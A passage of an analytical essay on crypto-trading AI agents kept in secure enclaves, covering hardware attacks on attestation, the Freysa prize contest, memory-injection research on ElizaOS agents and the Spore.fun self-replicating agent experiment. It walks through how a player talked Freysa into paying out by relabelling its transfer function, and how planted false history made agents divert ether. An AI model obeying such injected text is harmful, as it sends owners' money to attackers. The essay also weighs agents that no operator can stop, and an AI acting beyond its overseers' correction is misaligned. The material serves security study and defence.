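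One commenter on the engineer's essay asked whether this meant admitting that enclaves do not work and that everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that current enclaves fail when an attacker has the machine, and that a large cloud company's endorsement shows that no outside attacker has it. This is a fair answer to the threat of a stranger with an interposer, but it does not address the threat from the cloud company itself or from a government that can give it orders. The engineer conceded that the problem of governments remains.

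Approved hosting could put most agents in a few companies' data centres. A network might have hundreds of independent operators and still run entirely on Google's machines in the United States. Using smaller providers in other countries would spread the risk of a government order, but users would have to judge the security of many unfamiliar data centres.

Another objection is that whoever controls admission controls the network. The engineer wrote that a network with an invitation list is not really decentralised. Another commenter replied that a network with no filter lets one person join under many names and outvote everyone else, and that existing members could make the network more decentralised over time by admitting newcomers carefully. The commenter has a point about voting, but the more immediate worry for an agent's owner is that existing members could admit an accomplice whose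 machine then receives the agent's keys, or refuse every host willing to run the agent. The power to refuse hosts also affects whether people can shut an agent down.

Some researchers want hardware that would make endorsements unnecessary. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on openly designed chips that would not store a key but regenerate it when needed from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing tends to destroy these variations. The engineer expects this work to take years, so for now a developer who wants protection from physical attack has to choose a company to trust.

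### Attacks through software

Guards and locks do not stop software attacks, which a host can carry out remotely. The most serious recent example for attestation affects AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker can run code on the chip's security coprocessor and then read a secret seed from its fuses. The chip derives its attestation key from this seed, so the attack exposes the AMD secret that the TEE.fail team did not report extracting. A firmware update might block the attack, but it cannot replace a seed that an attacker already has, a problem dstack's developers had warned about with chip-bound secrets.

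Another attack, BadAML, exploits the tables that a host supplies to describe a virtual machine's hardware. The tables contain small programs that the virtual machine's kernel runs, and a malicious program can read and change encrypted memory. The German company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. Developers can defend against the attack by including the tables in the measurement, as Intel's firmware does when correctly configured. But the Ritual engineer says Google publishes no signed reference values for its tables, so a customer has no official value to compare with the one in the quote.

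Sardar (2026) lists several other flaws with official vulnerability numbers, including Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked, which have severity scores between 4.0 and 5.9 out of 10. A flaw in attested TLS, a way of tying a quote to an encrypted connection, scores 7.5 and requires no physical access. An attacker connects to a genuine enclave and reuses details from that connection in a separate one with the victim. The victim believes it has a private connection to the enclave, but the attacker can read everything sent over it. Any service that sends wallet keys this way would need to rule out the attack. Developers can fix the protocol without new hardware, and Sakurai expects that performing attestation after the connection is established would prevent the attack.

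A host may also be able to read an agent's prompts without taking its keys. Unmitigated Risk cites TDXRay, an attack that reconstructed prompts to a language model running inside an encrypted virtual machine. Flashbots says Intel has changed TDX to limit how often a hypervisor can interrupt a virtual machine and to add noise to what the hypervisor can observe. These changes make spying of this general kind harder but do not rule it out. A trading agent's prompts may be worth nearly as much as its wallet, because a host that knows the agent is about to buy can buy first.

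## Freysa and ElizaOS: agents talked or tricked into paying

The hardware attacks of 2025 let a thief copy an agent's key. Attackers have also used text to get agents to sign payments, without learning the agents' keys. In November 2024, players of a public game tried to talk an agent called Freysa out of its money, and one succeeded. A few months later, researchers tricked trading agents built with the ElizaOS framework into paying strangers.

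### A prize for one broken rule

On 22 November 2024, Freysa's makers put the agent in charge of a pool of ether and invited strangers to get the money out. They instructed it never to release the pool, whatever anyone said. Players paid for each message, and the first player whose message led the agent to approve a transfer would win the whole pool. The software developer Willison described the game in *0xfreysa/agent* as effectively a prompt injection contest with a cash prize.

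According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before, up to $4,500. The makers added 70 per cent of the fees to the pool.

`price of message n = $10 × 1.0078^(n − 1)`

A player known as p0pular.eth won with the 482nd message. By then, 195 people had taken part. The formula gives a price of about $420 for that message, but The Block reports $449.22 and Willison $444.36. Players paid in ether, so changes in its dollar price probably explain the differences.

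The Block puts the prize at $47,316.05, and PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say* gives it as 13.19 ether. At these message prices, 482 messages would bring in about $53,000, and the prize's 70 per cent share would be only about $37,000. Starlog's *Freysa*, an unsigned summary of the game's code, mentions a starting pool of $3,000, which would explain part of the gap. A rise in the price of ether may explain some of the rest.

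The agent refused 481 of the 482 messages, or 99.8 per cent, and still lost everything. If every message had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of them would work is:

`1 − 0.998^482 ≈ 0.62`

The real odds of winning probably improved during the game, because players could study the agent's published prompt and source code between attempts. The growing prize also gave them more reason to try. When a message cost $449.22 and the prize was $47,316, sending one was worthwhile for anyone with a better than 1 per cent chance of winning.

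### Why the winning message worked

Earlier players had posed as security auditors or made emotional and philosophical appeals to get the agent to break its rule, and it refused. The winner instead made the payout look like something the rule allowed. The Decoder reported that the player pretended to have administrator access and stopped the agent from showing its usual warnings. The player then told the agent that the function for approving transfers was for accepting incoming money, and offered a $100 donation. The agent called the function to accept the donation, and the software sent the player the whole pool.

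The rule forbade the agent to send money, but the model had to work out from text which function sent it, and the attacker could add to that text. The software that made the transfer acted on the function call and could not examine the reason for it. A little ordinary code could have exposed the trick, because incoming payments on Ethereum need no approval and no $100 had arrived. A contract that could never pay out would have kept the money safer, but then nobody could have won the game. An agent that pays suppliers has the same difficulty, because it must be able to pay to be useful.

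Players also won the second and third contests. The second, worth $12,920.08, ended much like the first. In the third, players had to get the agent to say "I love you" within five messages. The makers hid the agent's instructions at first and revealed them gradually over seven days, but a player still won $20,843.04.

Secret instructions are a poor fit for an attested agent, because followers cannot judge the agent without knowing what its operator told it to do. Once the operator publishes the instructions and the code, an attacker can run a private copy of the agent and practise on it. Freysa's rising fees penalised failed attempts on the real agent but did not limit practice on private copies.

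### A plain request on Twitter

Freysa's makers had invited the attack. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. People were using it to manage real investments, and in early 2025 bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total.

ElizaOS keeps wallet keys and passwords away from the model by storing them in separate components called plugins. The model can tell the Ethereum plugin to send an amount to an address, and the plugin signs the transaction without showing the model the key. Patlan and colleagues confirmed that this separation worked, but the plugin did not check whether the owner wanted the payment.

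In the first test, an agent with a Twitter account and an Ethereum wallet answered replies to its posts. One reply simply asked for a transfer of 0.001 ether, and the agent sent it, first on a test network and then again with real ether.

The researchers then marked all text from Twitter as untrusted data and warned the model not to follow harmful instructions in it. This stopped the plain request, but it failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS keeps a single history of all its conversations, so the model's input included the owner's payment along with the stranger's request. Because the history already contained a similar transaction, the model no longer treated the request as suspicious.

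### How a false record outlasts its conversation

Patlan and colleagues divide the model's input, or context, into four parts:

`context = (user's prompt, outside data, fixed knowledge, history)`

An ordinary prompt injection changes the prompt or outside data, and its effect may end with that exchange. A memory injection can also affect later conversations, because the software gives the model the altered history again.

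In the main demonstration, the attacker sent an ElizaOS agent a message on Discord, a chat service, that contained invented conversation history and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered only the question, so its reply gave no sign that anything was wrong, but ElizaOS saved the entire message in its database. When another user later asked the agent on Twitter to send some ether, ElizaOS retrieved the invented history along with the real one, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address.

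The false record outlasted the Discord conversation because the model retains nothing between conversations, and the software rebuilds its context from the database each time. A false record therefore survives restarts, affects every user who shares the memory, and works on platforms where the attacker has never posted. The model also cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's message from the agent's own history once both are stored in memory. ElizaOS stores completed transactions too, so each diverted payment could become a precedent for the next.

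An attacker who can write directly to the agent's database doesn't need to talk to the agent. Patlan and colleagues tested this with an agent for Cosmos, a group of connected blockchains. They added one false instruction to its database, and the agent diverted a genuine transfer on a test network. Many ElizaOS bots keep their memory in online storage, where a careless permission setting or a stolen password could give an outsider this access.

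*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), which draws on interviews with 13 people experienced in deploying decentralised agents, reports a similar case outside the laboratory. One developer recalled that at Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents create new agents, adversaries flooded an agent's Twitter feed with mentions of a token until the agent treated the token as its own. This is a single recollection and leaves unclear whether anybody lost money, but it suggests that attackers can sometimes plant a false record by repetition alone.

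### Success rates in 2025

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a simulated cryptocurrency environment, to measure how often such attacks succeed. It contains 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and placing an order that follows the recent trend. They paired these tasks with 564 attacks that tried to change the token, the recipient, a vote or some other detail. They ran each attack both as a prompt injection hidden in data the agent retrieved and as a false entry in its memory.

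They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 from Anthropic. They ran each model with three prompts: an ordinary one, one that warned about harmful instructions in the model's memory and tools, and one that required the model to get the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. In every run, they also placed markers around retrieved text, instructing the model to treat it as data.

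The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 78 trading tasks.

| Model and instructions | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful prompt injections | Successful memory injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 68 of 78 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, security warning | 71 of 78 | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, confirmation required | 11 of 78 | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, ordinary prompt | 74 of 78 | Under 1% | 74% |
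| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security warning | 73 of 78 | Under 1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation required | 61 of 78 | Under 1% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was almost immune to prompt injection, but 55.1 per cent of memory injections against it succeeded across all tasks and instructions. Warnings can teach a model to distrust commands in a web page, but they work less well on memory, because the agent is supposed to act on what it has learned about its user.

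The confirmation rule seemed to protect GPT-4o partly because the model did so little under it, finishing only 11 of 78 tasks when nobody was attacking it. The rule didn't help GPT-4o-mini at all on the voting and NFT tasks, where the false records were most persuasive. Memory injections succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the ordinary prompt and 89 per cent with the rule. Some of the false records included a claim that the user had already given approval.

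The comparison favoured prompt injection in one respect, since those attacks addressed the user and the model by name and the false memories did not. But the memory tests also skipped the hard part of a real attack. Patlan and colleagues put the false record straight into the model's context, whereas an attacker has to get it stored and then retrieved at the right moment:

`chance of theft = P(stored) × P(retrieved) × P(model obeys)`

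The benchmark measures only the last of these and assumes the other two have already happened. In ElizaOS, those two were easy to achieve because the software saved whole messages and shared one memory among all users. A framework that kept each user's history separate would make the Discord attack much harder, even with the same model.

The best defence Patlan and colleagues tested was further training. They trained a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory attacks added and 3,000 ordinary ones. On 31 simpler tasks with 121 attacks, this cut the success rate of memory injection from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent, and the model completed ordinary tasks slightly more often than before. However, the same team wrote the training and test attacks, and an attacker who knew about the training would look for a different approach.

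These models are all old now, so their success rates are little guide to what an attacker could achieve against a current one. Stronger models in the study resisted both kinds of attack better, and their resistance to prompt injection improved the most. But an agent with a wallet needs an extremely low failure rate, because an attacker may be able to try many times. Freysa's players paid for every attempt, whereas anyone can reply to an agent on Twitter for free. If a model obeyed one malicious message in 10,000, someone who sent 10,000 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The January 2026 attack on the coding assistant Cline shows that hidden instructions still worked against agents in real use long after these tests.

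Some attacks would work even on a model that never obeyed a stranger's instruction, because they feed the agent false information while it follows its owner's strategy. Patlan and colleagues point out that many trading agents use social media to judge the market. An attacker can open hundreds of accounts, praise a worthless token until the agent buys it, and then sell at the higher price.

### What an enclave would have changed

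By February 2025, Freysa's makers were using Amazon's Nitro enclaves for its keys and transactions, according to onchainlu's *Freysa*. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes a contest that month in which the players' AI "twins" acted through an enclave. It is unclear from either account whether the first game used an enclave, and neither The Block nor Willison mentions one.

Running Freysa in an enclave would not have protected the prize. An injected prompt does not change an agent's measurement, so a key service like dstack's would still have correctly identified Freysa as approved code. The program ran as its makers had published it, but its input was hostile. Attestation could have proved only that the approved program made the payment.

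Enclaves could have made the game fairer, however. A developer who controls an ordinary server can send the pool to an accomplice and invent a clever message to explain the payout. If both the agent and its model had run in enclaves, players could have ruled this out, but not the possibility that the developer had entered the game under another name.

This gap also matters for agents with investors' money. Keeping the wallet key inside a secure processor does not make an agent unruggable if its operator can talk it into paying. An operator who has given up the key and the right to change the code can still send the agent a message, as any stranger can. The operator also wrote the prompt and knows where it is weak. If the agent pays, the blockchain will show a transfer to an unknown address, and investors will have trouble telling whether the money went to an outside thief or to the operator.

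Enclaves protect better against some memory attacks. TEE_HEE kept its database inside the enclave, and dstack encrypts an agent's disk, so an outsider who reaches the storage cannot simply insert a false instruction. This blocks the method Patlan and colleagues used in the Cosmos test, but not the Discord attack, because there the agent's own software saves the false record.

Secure storage then preserves the false record. When Freysa's makers replace one enclave with another, the old one bundles the agent's memory into a Merkle tree, whose single hash depends on every entry. The new enclave checks the hash and rejects the memory if anyone has altered it. A false record from a conversation would pass this check, because nobody has changed it since the agent saved it. Freysa's notary enclaves, which certify what a website displayed, would also certify that a malicious post appeared on Twitter.

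### An operator who cannot step in

On an ordinary server, an operator who notices a problem can rewrite the prompt, delete the false record or stop the program before the next payment. Self-custody removes some or all of these powers. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary and decentralised agents were both vulnerable to memory injection, but only ordinary agents had a kill switch by default. They call this a governance dilemma, because the protections against a dishonest operator also prevent an honest one from helping.

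Removing the operator's control over an agent makes little difference to a theft that takes one payment. Freysa's software sent the prize as soon as the model approved it, so the operator could have prevented the loss only by building in a delay or a second approval beforehand.

A false memory does more damage the longer it stays. Suppose an agent makes five payments a day of 0.1 ether each, and a false record diverts all of them. An operator who notices after one day and can delete the record immediately loses 0.5 ether. On dstack, the operator would have to write a version of the agent that removes the record and get it approved. A 72-hour timelock would allow three more days of diverted payments, bringing the loss to 2 ether. If the developer has permanently given up the right to approve new code, the payments continue until the wallet is empty or somebody stops the machine.

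The operator may also struggle to find the cause. Payments on a blockchain are public, so anyone can see that money is going to a strange address. But the memory that led to them is encrypted, and the operator can read it only if the approved code lets them. Moving the agent to another machine doesn't help, because the new machine receives the same disk key and so the same false record. Ritual's persistent agents would likewise recover the false record from their encrypted copies.

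Freysa's makers compromised by limiting when its code can change. According to onchainlu, the enclave has exclusive control during a fixed period called an epoch, and members of a committee can propose code changes only towards the end of it. A minimum number of members must approve each change. The committee could add a check that removes false records, or rewrite a prompt that players have learned to defeat. A longer epoch gives the agent more independence, but it also gives an attacker more time before the committee can respond. The committee could also approve a version that pays its own members, as the signers of a dstack multisig could.

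Several of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed wanted someone to keep a narrower power over agents. One proposed human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, and another suggested a group whose members could jointly freeze an agent. A veto would not let its holder spend the agent's money or change its decisions. It would help against a steered agent only if payments were delayed long enough for a person to review them. An agent that trades within seconds could not wait that long, so it would have to rely on spending limits.

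The victim of a diverted payment may not know whom to blame. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that responsibility for such agents is spread across designers, infrastructure providers, investors and the people who govern the protocols. In the Discord example, the user gave a correct instruction, the agent's code was unmodified, and the host could not see the memory. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team remained legally responsible for whatever its agent did because the team kept it running. A team that could no longer correct its agent would have accepted that liability with no way to limit it.

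### When the operator's access is the way in

Thieves can also exploit an operator's access to an agent. In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that commented on cryptocurrency markets, lost ether to an intruder who reportedly got in through its operator's control panel. If that account is right, the intruder did not need to fool the model. Self-custody might have prevented the theft, because the agent would not have taken orders from a control panel.

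Patlan and colleagues cite a related demonstration on Virtuals, a platform for building agents, in which attackers changed the files containing agents' standing instructions so that the agents promoted fraudulent tokens. An enclave could have helped there too if its measurement had covered the instructions, because a key service would then have withheld the altered agent's keys.

However, putting AIXBT in an enclave without changing its program would probably have achieved nothing. If the approved code accepts payment orders from a control panel, it will accept them from anyone who has the panel's password, and its attestation quote will stay valid. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the panel's power over payments. The wallet that approves new code on dstack poses the same problem, because a thief could use it to approve code that makes the payments, though this would take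 longer.

A developer therefore has to weigh the risk that someone breaks into the operator's controls against the risk that someone manipulates an agent whose operator has no controls. An agent that only makes scheduled payments to a fixed list of addresses gives strangers few chances to manipulate it, so its developer can remove the operator's controls at fairly low risk. An agent that reads public replies and can pay anyone gives them many more chances, so its operator is likely to need a way to intervene, such as a button that only pauses payments. An intruder who gained access to that button could disrupt the agent's business, perhaps for a ransom, but could not take the money.

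## Spore.fun: agents that must pay to keep running

An operator who cannot touch an agent's wallet may still pay for its machine and language model. If that operator leaves, the agent stops unless the money comes from somewhere else. Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, and his team launched Spore.fun in December 2024 to see whether agents could pay for themselves. Each agent ran on ElizaOS in an enclave hosted by Phala and issued its own token on Solana, a blockchain popular with speculators. The proceeds were meant to cover the agent's rent, and an agent whose token did well could create new agents.

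### Earn, reproduce or stop

In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (Tong, 2024), Spore.fun's founder promised agents that would survive and reproduce "completely free from human intervention". He also told readers not to trust the system with their savings.

The cryptocurrency writer 0xjs lists ten rules, among them that only AI may create AI, that each agent must earn its own wealth, and that failure means self-destruction. In practice an agent's life went like this:

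1. The agent created a token on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens, and bought 10.1 per cent of the supply. It kept 10 per cent and gave the rest to ai16z, an investment fund from the creator of ElizaOS.
2. It posted on Twitter to attract buyers. Its rent came out of its own holdings.
3. If the total value of its token reached $500,000, trading moved to a pool on Raydium, a Solana exchange, and the agent could reproduce.
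4. The parent sold tokens worth 10 SOL (Solana's currency) to fund a child. The software copied the parent's settings with random changes, for instance to how often the agent posted. The child gave 5 per cent of its own token to its parent.
5. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, shut down, and its remaining money went to a common treasury.

Every dollar in what Phala calls a "closed-loop economy" came from outsiders who bought the tokens. The $500,000 target also overstates what an agent had, because it counts every token in existence at the latest price. The agent's own tenth would have been worth $50,000 on paper.

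*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the experiment as a case of artificial life. Earlier artificial-life programs, such as Tierra and Avida, let digital organisms evolve in closed simulations, where new behaviour stopped appearing after an initial burst. Hu and Rong wanted to know whether new behaviour would keep appearing if agents dealt with real markets and real people. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent from January to April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on Solana, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. They thank Tong and a colleague at Phala for supplying data, which means much of their inside information comes from the company that built Spore.fun.

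The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. All 13 descendants stopped within five months, and by 18 May 2025 only the original was still running. Hu and Rong concluded that five generations had not demonstrated open-ended evolution.

### Snipers and patches

The first serious threat came from "snipers", traders and bots that buy new tokens the moment they appear. On Pump.fun, a token's price rises by formula as people buy it, so the first buyers pay the least and can sell to those who come later. A parent agent had to send money to a new wallet before launching a child. Snipers watched the public blockchain for this payment and bought up the initial supply in the same block as the launch, leaving ordinary buyers unable to get tokens at a reasonable price and the new agent with no market.

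Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" in this way. They presumably mean the first attempt at offspring, since the original agent survived. The developers rushed out a patch that launched seven candidate tokens at once and kept the one snipers had touched least. People who had bought one of the other six in good faith complained of a "pre-announced rug". A second patch had the agent create candidates one at a time, abandon any with suspicious early trading, and publish a token's address only when the buyers looked genuine.

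Both defences were patches written by people, not by the agents. Without them, according to Hu and Rong, snipers might have ended the family line early. The parents launched the children, so the patches must have changed how running agents behaved, unless the developers did the launching themselves. Either way, people could alter the experiment while it was under way.

They also helped set the rules for their descendants. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute to the settings of the next generation, Adam tweeted that he wanted no such features in his children, while Eve welcomed the idea. The two had identical code, and Hu and Rong attribute the difference to their separate conversation histories and the randomness of language models. Tong then used the disagreement to give each line its own rules. Adam's line would launch tokens without protection against snipers. Eve's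 would accept human proposals, cap each person's contribution, and reserve fixed shares of the treasury for trading liquidity, running costs and the parent's profit.

### Suppliers and substitutes

The agent's key may be safe in its enclave, but the agent cannot do much with the key alone. It continuously needs services from other companies, and each of them can refuse to provide them.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | Possible substitute |
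|---|---|---|
| Enclave hosting | Phala | Other enclave hosts, if somebody moves the program, its data and its keys |
| A language model | The model's supplier, or a service that forwards requests to it | Rival models, or an open model on a rented graphics processor |
| Access to Solana | Companies that relay queries and transactions, or Solana's validators acting together | Many other relay companies, but no other blockchain, because the token exists only on Solana |
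| An exchange | Whoever runs the exchange's website | Other exchanges, if traders follow |
| A Twitter account | Twitter | Other social networks, without the existing followers |
| Buyers for its token | Every buyer, at any time | Gifts, or fees for useful work |

Most of the substitutes are available, but an agent can use them only if its program already includes a way to switch. Model suppliers regularly retire old versions, and Hu and colleagues point out that a retired model or a banned account can halt an agent instantly. An operator could replace a retired model in minutes by entering the name of a newer one, but an agent whose program names only one model and one supplier cannot. All Spore.fun's agents used the same model, so a single decision by its supplier could have stopped them all at once.

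Several companies rent out enclaves, but an agent that gets its wallet key from Phala's key service can move only to a machine that the service accepts, which makes its hosting harder to replace.

Twitter is the supplier with the most detailed conditions. In 2025 it limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, with further limits for each half-hour. Spore.fun's surviving agent averaged about 143 a day. Accounts that used Twitter's developer interface had to keep a verified phone number on record, so an agent using it would normally depend on a person or a phone company. In April 2025 Twitter introduced a policy against "inauthentic accounts" that allowed it to suspend bots it considered manipulative.

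The buyers are the least dependable of all. One manager at a decentralised finance company told Hu and colleagues that cryptocurrency enthusiasts treated money they put into such an agent as "fun tokens" they did not mind losing. People who pay for amusement will stop when they get bored, and they can do so without notice.

### How long the money lasts

Six days after launch, 0xjs put the total value of the original agent's token at $40 million and the agent's own holdings at $4.3 million. In May 2025, Hu and Rong found that the token's total value was $1.1 million and the agent's wallet was worth $114,072.45. On both dates the agent's holdings were worth about a tenth of the token's total value, the share its rules required it to keep. The wallet therefore probably held little besides the agent's own token.

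Its running costs were small by comparison. In 2025 Phala charged $0.139 an hour, or $3.34 a day, for an enclave with two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. If the agent used one of these, it would have spent about $480 on hosting between the minting of its token and the May count, while its holdings lost more than $4 million in paper value.

It would also have had to pay for a model. Suppliers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency. SCRT Labs' *Simple, Transparent Pricing* lists the open model DeepSeek-R1, running in an enclave, at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. If each of 143 daily posts required the model to read 5,000 tokens and write 1,000, the daily cost would be:

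`143 × (5,000 × $0.50 + 1,000 × $2.00) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.64`

Hosting and model together then come to $3.98 a day. To avoid model suppliers altogether, an agent could run a smaller open model on its own graphics processor. Phala's *Simple, transparent pricing* listed a suitable processor from $2.56 an hour with a six-month commitment, which brings the total to $64.78 a day.

With $114,072 in cash, the agent could pay these bills for a very long time. But it would first have to sell its own token, and a large sale pushes the price down. Suppose the whole balance was in that token, and the trading pool held $50,000 worth of SOL and the same value of the agent's tokens. Under the constant-product rule, ignoring fees, selling everything would bring in:

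`$50,000 × 114,072 / (50,000 + 114,072) ≈ $34,800`

The sale would also cut the token's price by about 91 per cent, which under Spore.fun's rules could itself get the agent stopped.

| Source of the model | Cost per day | Time covered by $114,072 in cash | Time covered by $34,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier | $3.98 | 78 years | 24 years |
| The agent's own graphics processor | $64.78 | 4.8 years | 18 months |

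These figures leave out transaction fees and any charge for access to Twitter, and the size of the pool is a guess. The token's price has also changed since then. FX Empire's *Spore* lists it at about $0.000117 on 26 September of either 2025 or 2026. If the supply is one billion, the usual number on Pump.fun, the agent's tenth would have been worth about $11,700 before any loss from selling. That would pay for eight years of the cheaper arrangement or six months of the more expensive one.

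Even so, an agent of this kind costs only $4 a day to run, so $1,000 in cash could have kept one of the 13 descendants going for about eight months. Hu and Rong do not record why each of them stopped, but the project's rules are a more likely cause than the bill for an agent that had once been worth $500,000 on paper. A developer told Hu and colleagues that if an agent's market value fell for two weeks, its "health score" would trigger a kill switch and the server would stop running it. The makers' rule would therefore have stopped an unpopular agent even if it could still pay for its server.

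It is also unclear whether any agent paid its own hosting costs. Hu and Rong say that self-funding was part of the design and that it worked, but they give no figures for payments from an agent to Phala. Phala both created and hosted the experiment, so it had good reason to keep the original agent running regardless of its wallet balance.

### "Near-maximally sovereign"

Hu and Rong returned to Spore.fun in their 2026 essay, *Sovereign Agents*, and called it a "near-maximally sovereign configuration". They use sovereignty narrowly to mean that no single party can in practice end an agent's existence. An agent gets this property from what they call infrastructural hardness, which is how well the systems beneath it resist interference. Hardness depends partly on how widely the computing is spread, whether the agent alone holds its keys, whether anyone can change its code, and whether it can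 cover its costs without relying on one provider.

They rate Spore.fun highly because its agents had keys in enclaves, machines on Phala's network, contracts on Solana and tokens of their own. They write that even the original developers could not terminate a running agent or read its keys.

The claim about termination conflicts with their own case study, which mentions that the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent. The developer who described the health score to Hu and colleagues had helped add that switch. The developers may have removed it later, but the essay doesn't mention this. On the evidence from 2025, one party could stop every agent in the experiment, so Spore.fun fails Hu and Rong's definition.

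Spore.fun also does poorly on most of Hu and Rong's other criteria. The computing ran on one company's network, and people patched the launch procedure at least twice. The agents had tokens, but the tokens' value depended on what Twitter users found exciting that month. Hu and Rong mark Truth Terminal down because Twitter could suspend its account, yet Spore.fun's agents also found their buyers on Twitter, under the same rules.

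The claim about keys is more plausible. If the enclaves were secure and the code did not leak keys, the developers could not have read a wallet key off the server. They might still have been able to approve a new version that revealed it, depending on who controlled upgrades, which neither work explains. Spore.fun may therefore have offered good protection against theft by a host but very little assurance that an agent would keep running.

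Hu and Rong are right that layers of this kind can protect an agent, and they acknowledge that a failure at any layer can still stop it. But they combine the layers wrongly, because a hard layer does not compensate for a soft one when the agent needs both. Solana may be very difficult to interrupt, but that did not help an agent whose server Phala had stopped.

### What the builders want

People keep building these agents for reasons that have little to do with evolution. Hu and colleagues asked their 13 interviewees about these reasons in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, and analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum. The speakers included Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and TEE_HEE co-creator Andrew Miller.

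The sample leans heavily towards believers. The researchers wrote to known developers and asked them to suggest others, and five of the 13 participants worked for companies that supply decentralised computing or cloud services. None took part as a regulator or as an investor who had lost money. The study is a good guide to insiders' hopes and fears, but it can't show how common those hopes and fears are.

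Their main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that investors trusted an agent with its own keys because no human could dump its tokens on them. Another claimed that AIs would not trick people as humans do. This is not very reassuring, because people can trick the AIs. The creator of a social app had a more practical reason. Organisations that vote on how to spend shared money need somebody to carry out each decision, and with an agent "No one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction." Members can also compare the payments on the blockchain with what they voted for.

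The same people also had several worries. The app's creator reported that agents had published material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Two others feared that an agent with a wallet and a following could mobilise crowds and money through words alone. A founder worried about agents competing for capital, because an agent that needs buyers has reason to post whatever attracts them, an incentive built into Spore.fun's rules.

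The participants also disagreed about whether such agents exist yet. One developer said that his ran entirely in an enclave and that he had no access to its email or Twitter account. A manager objected that the models were not on a blockchain and that the agents communicated on centralised platforms, so the agent as a whole was not decentralised. A game developer added that most of today's agents would collapse without their data feeds or access to a model, a dependence that fits the list of suppliers better than the word "sovereign" does.

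For the same reason, a large number of deployed agents is weak evidence of how many could run without an operator. Hu and colleagues describe thousands of decentralised agents, with a total market value of $10 billion by December 2024. Those figures cover listed or traded agents, including any whose developer pays the hosting bill, renews the model account and approves updates. A company's count of the agents on its own platform would also include these.

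### An agent that asks for tips

Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes a more recent experiment, the Funding Agent, which has no token to sell. The Secret Network team built it as a proof of concept, and Autonomys supplies its storage. The agent runs inside SecretVM, Secret Network's enclave service, where it chats with visitors and tells them that each conversation uses up its computing time. Visitors who find it useful can send USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar, to its wallet. When its hosting credit runs low, the agent moves USDC from the wallet into its account with the host.

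This is a simpler and more reliable way to pay than Spore.fun's. A dollar of USDC buys a dollar of hosting, and the agent does not have to drive down the price of its own token to get it. SCRT Labs lists its smallest SecretVM at $0.03 an hour, or $0.72 a day. If the Funding Agent uses that size, a $5 gift keeps the machine running for nearly a week, though the model may cost extra.

The team has shown a working prototype with a public chat page and public records of its conversations. Autonomys gives no figures for how much visitors have donated, how often the agent has topped up its credit, or how long it has run on gifts alone. Without those figures, it would be a mistake to call the agent self-supporting. Famous agents can attract large gifts, such as the $50,000 in bitcoin that the investor Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal, but people have less reason to donate to an unknown chatbot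 that competes with free ones.

The agent is designed to continue on another machine if it loses its current one, but this has not been clearly demonstrated. It saves each conversation to a permanent storage network, and a new machine is meant to load the whole history and resume from there. But the wallet key was generated and sealed inside the old machine, and Autonomys does not explain how a replacement would recover it. A restored agent might therefore still have its record of every donor but lose access to the money they gave. Permanent storage would also preserve any false record that a visitor planted.

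Ritual's prepaid agents are further from proving the point, because the coins on its test network are free.

### After the operator leaves

Hu and colleagues write that agents can "continue running forever" as long as they can pay their computing costs in cryptocurrency. If an operator disappears and leaves an agent in an enclave, what happens to the agent depends first on whose money was covering those costs.

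If the operator was paying for hosting and abandons the agent, it soon stops. At $3.34 a day, a prepaid balance of $50 lasts about 15 days. However much money the agent has in its wallet, it will go offline unless its program can pay the host and the host accepts payment from it. The agent may also need a separate balance for its model. According to Phala, its promotional credit can currently pay for a machine but not for the company's own model service, so an abandoned agent could have a running computer but no model to use.

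Phala charges for disk space even when the machine is off, at about $10 a month for 100 gigabytes, and only deleting the machine stops the charge. If nobody pays and the host eventually deletes the disk, the agent would lose its memory and any money controlled by a key stored only on that disk. A key from Phala's key service would survive.

An agent that pays for itself lasts longer, and then the weak point is maintenance. Suppose it depends on five suppliers, and each month each has a 2 per cent chance of making a change that only a person can deal with, such as retiring a model or asking for a new phone verification. If these events are independent, the chance that the agent gets through a year is:

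`0.98^(5 × 12) ≈ 0.30`

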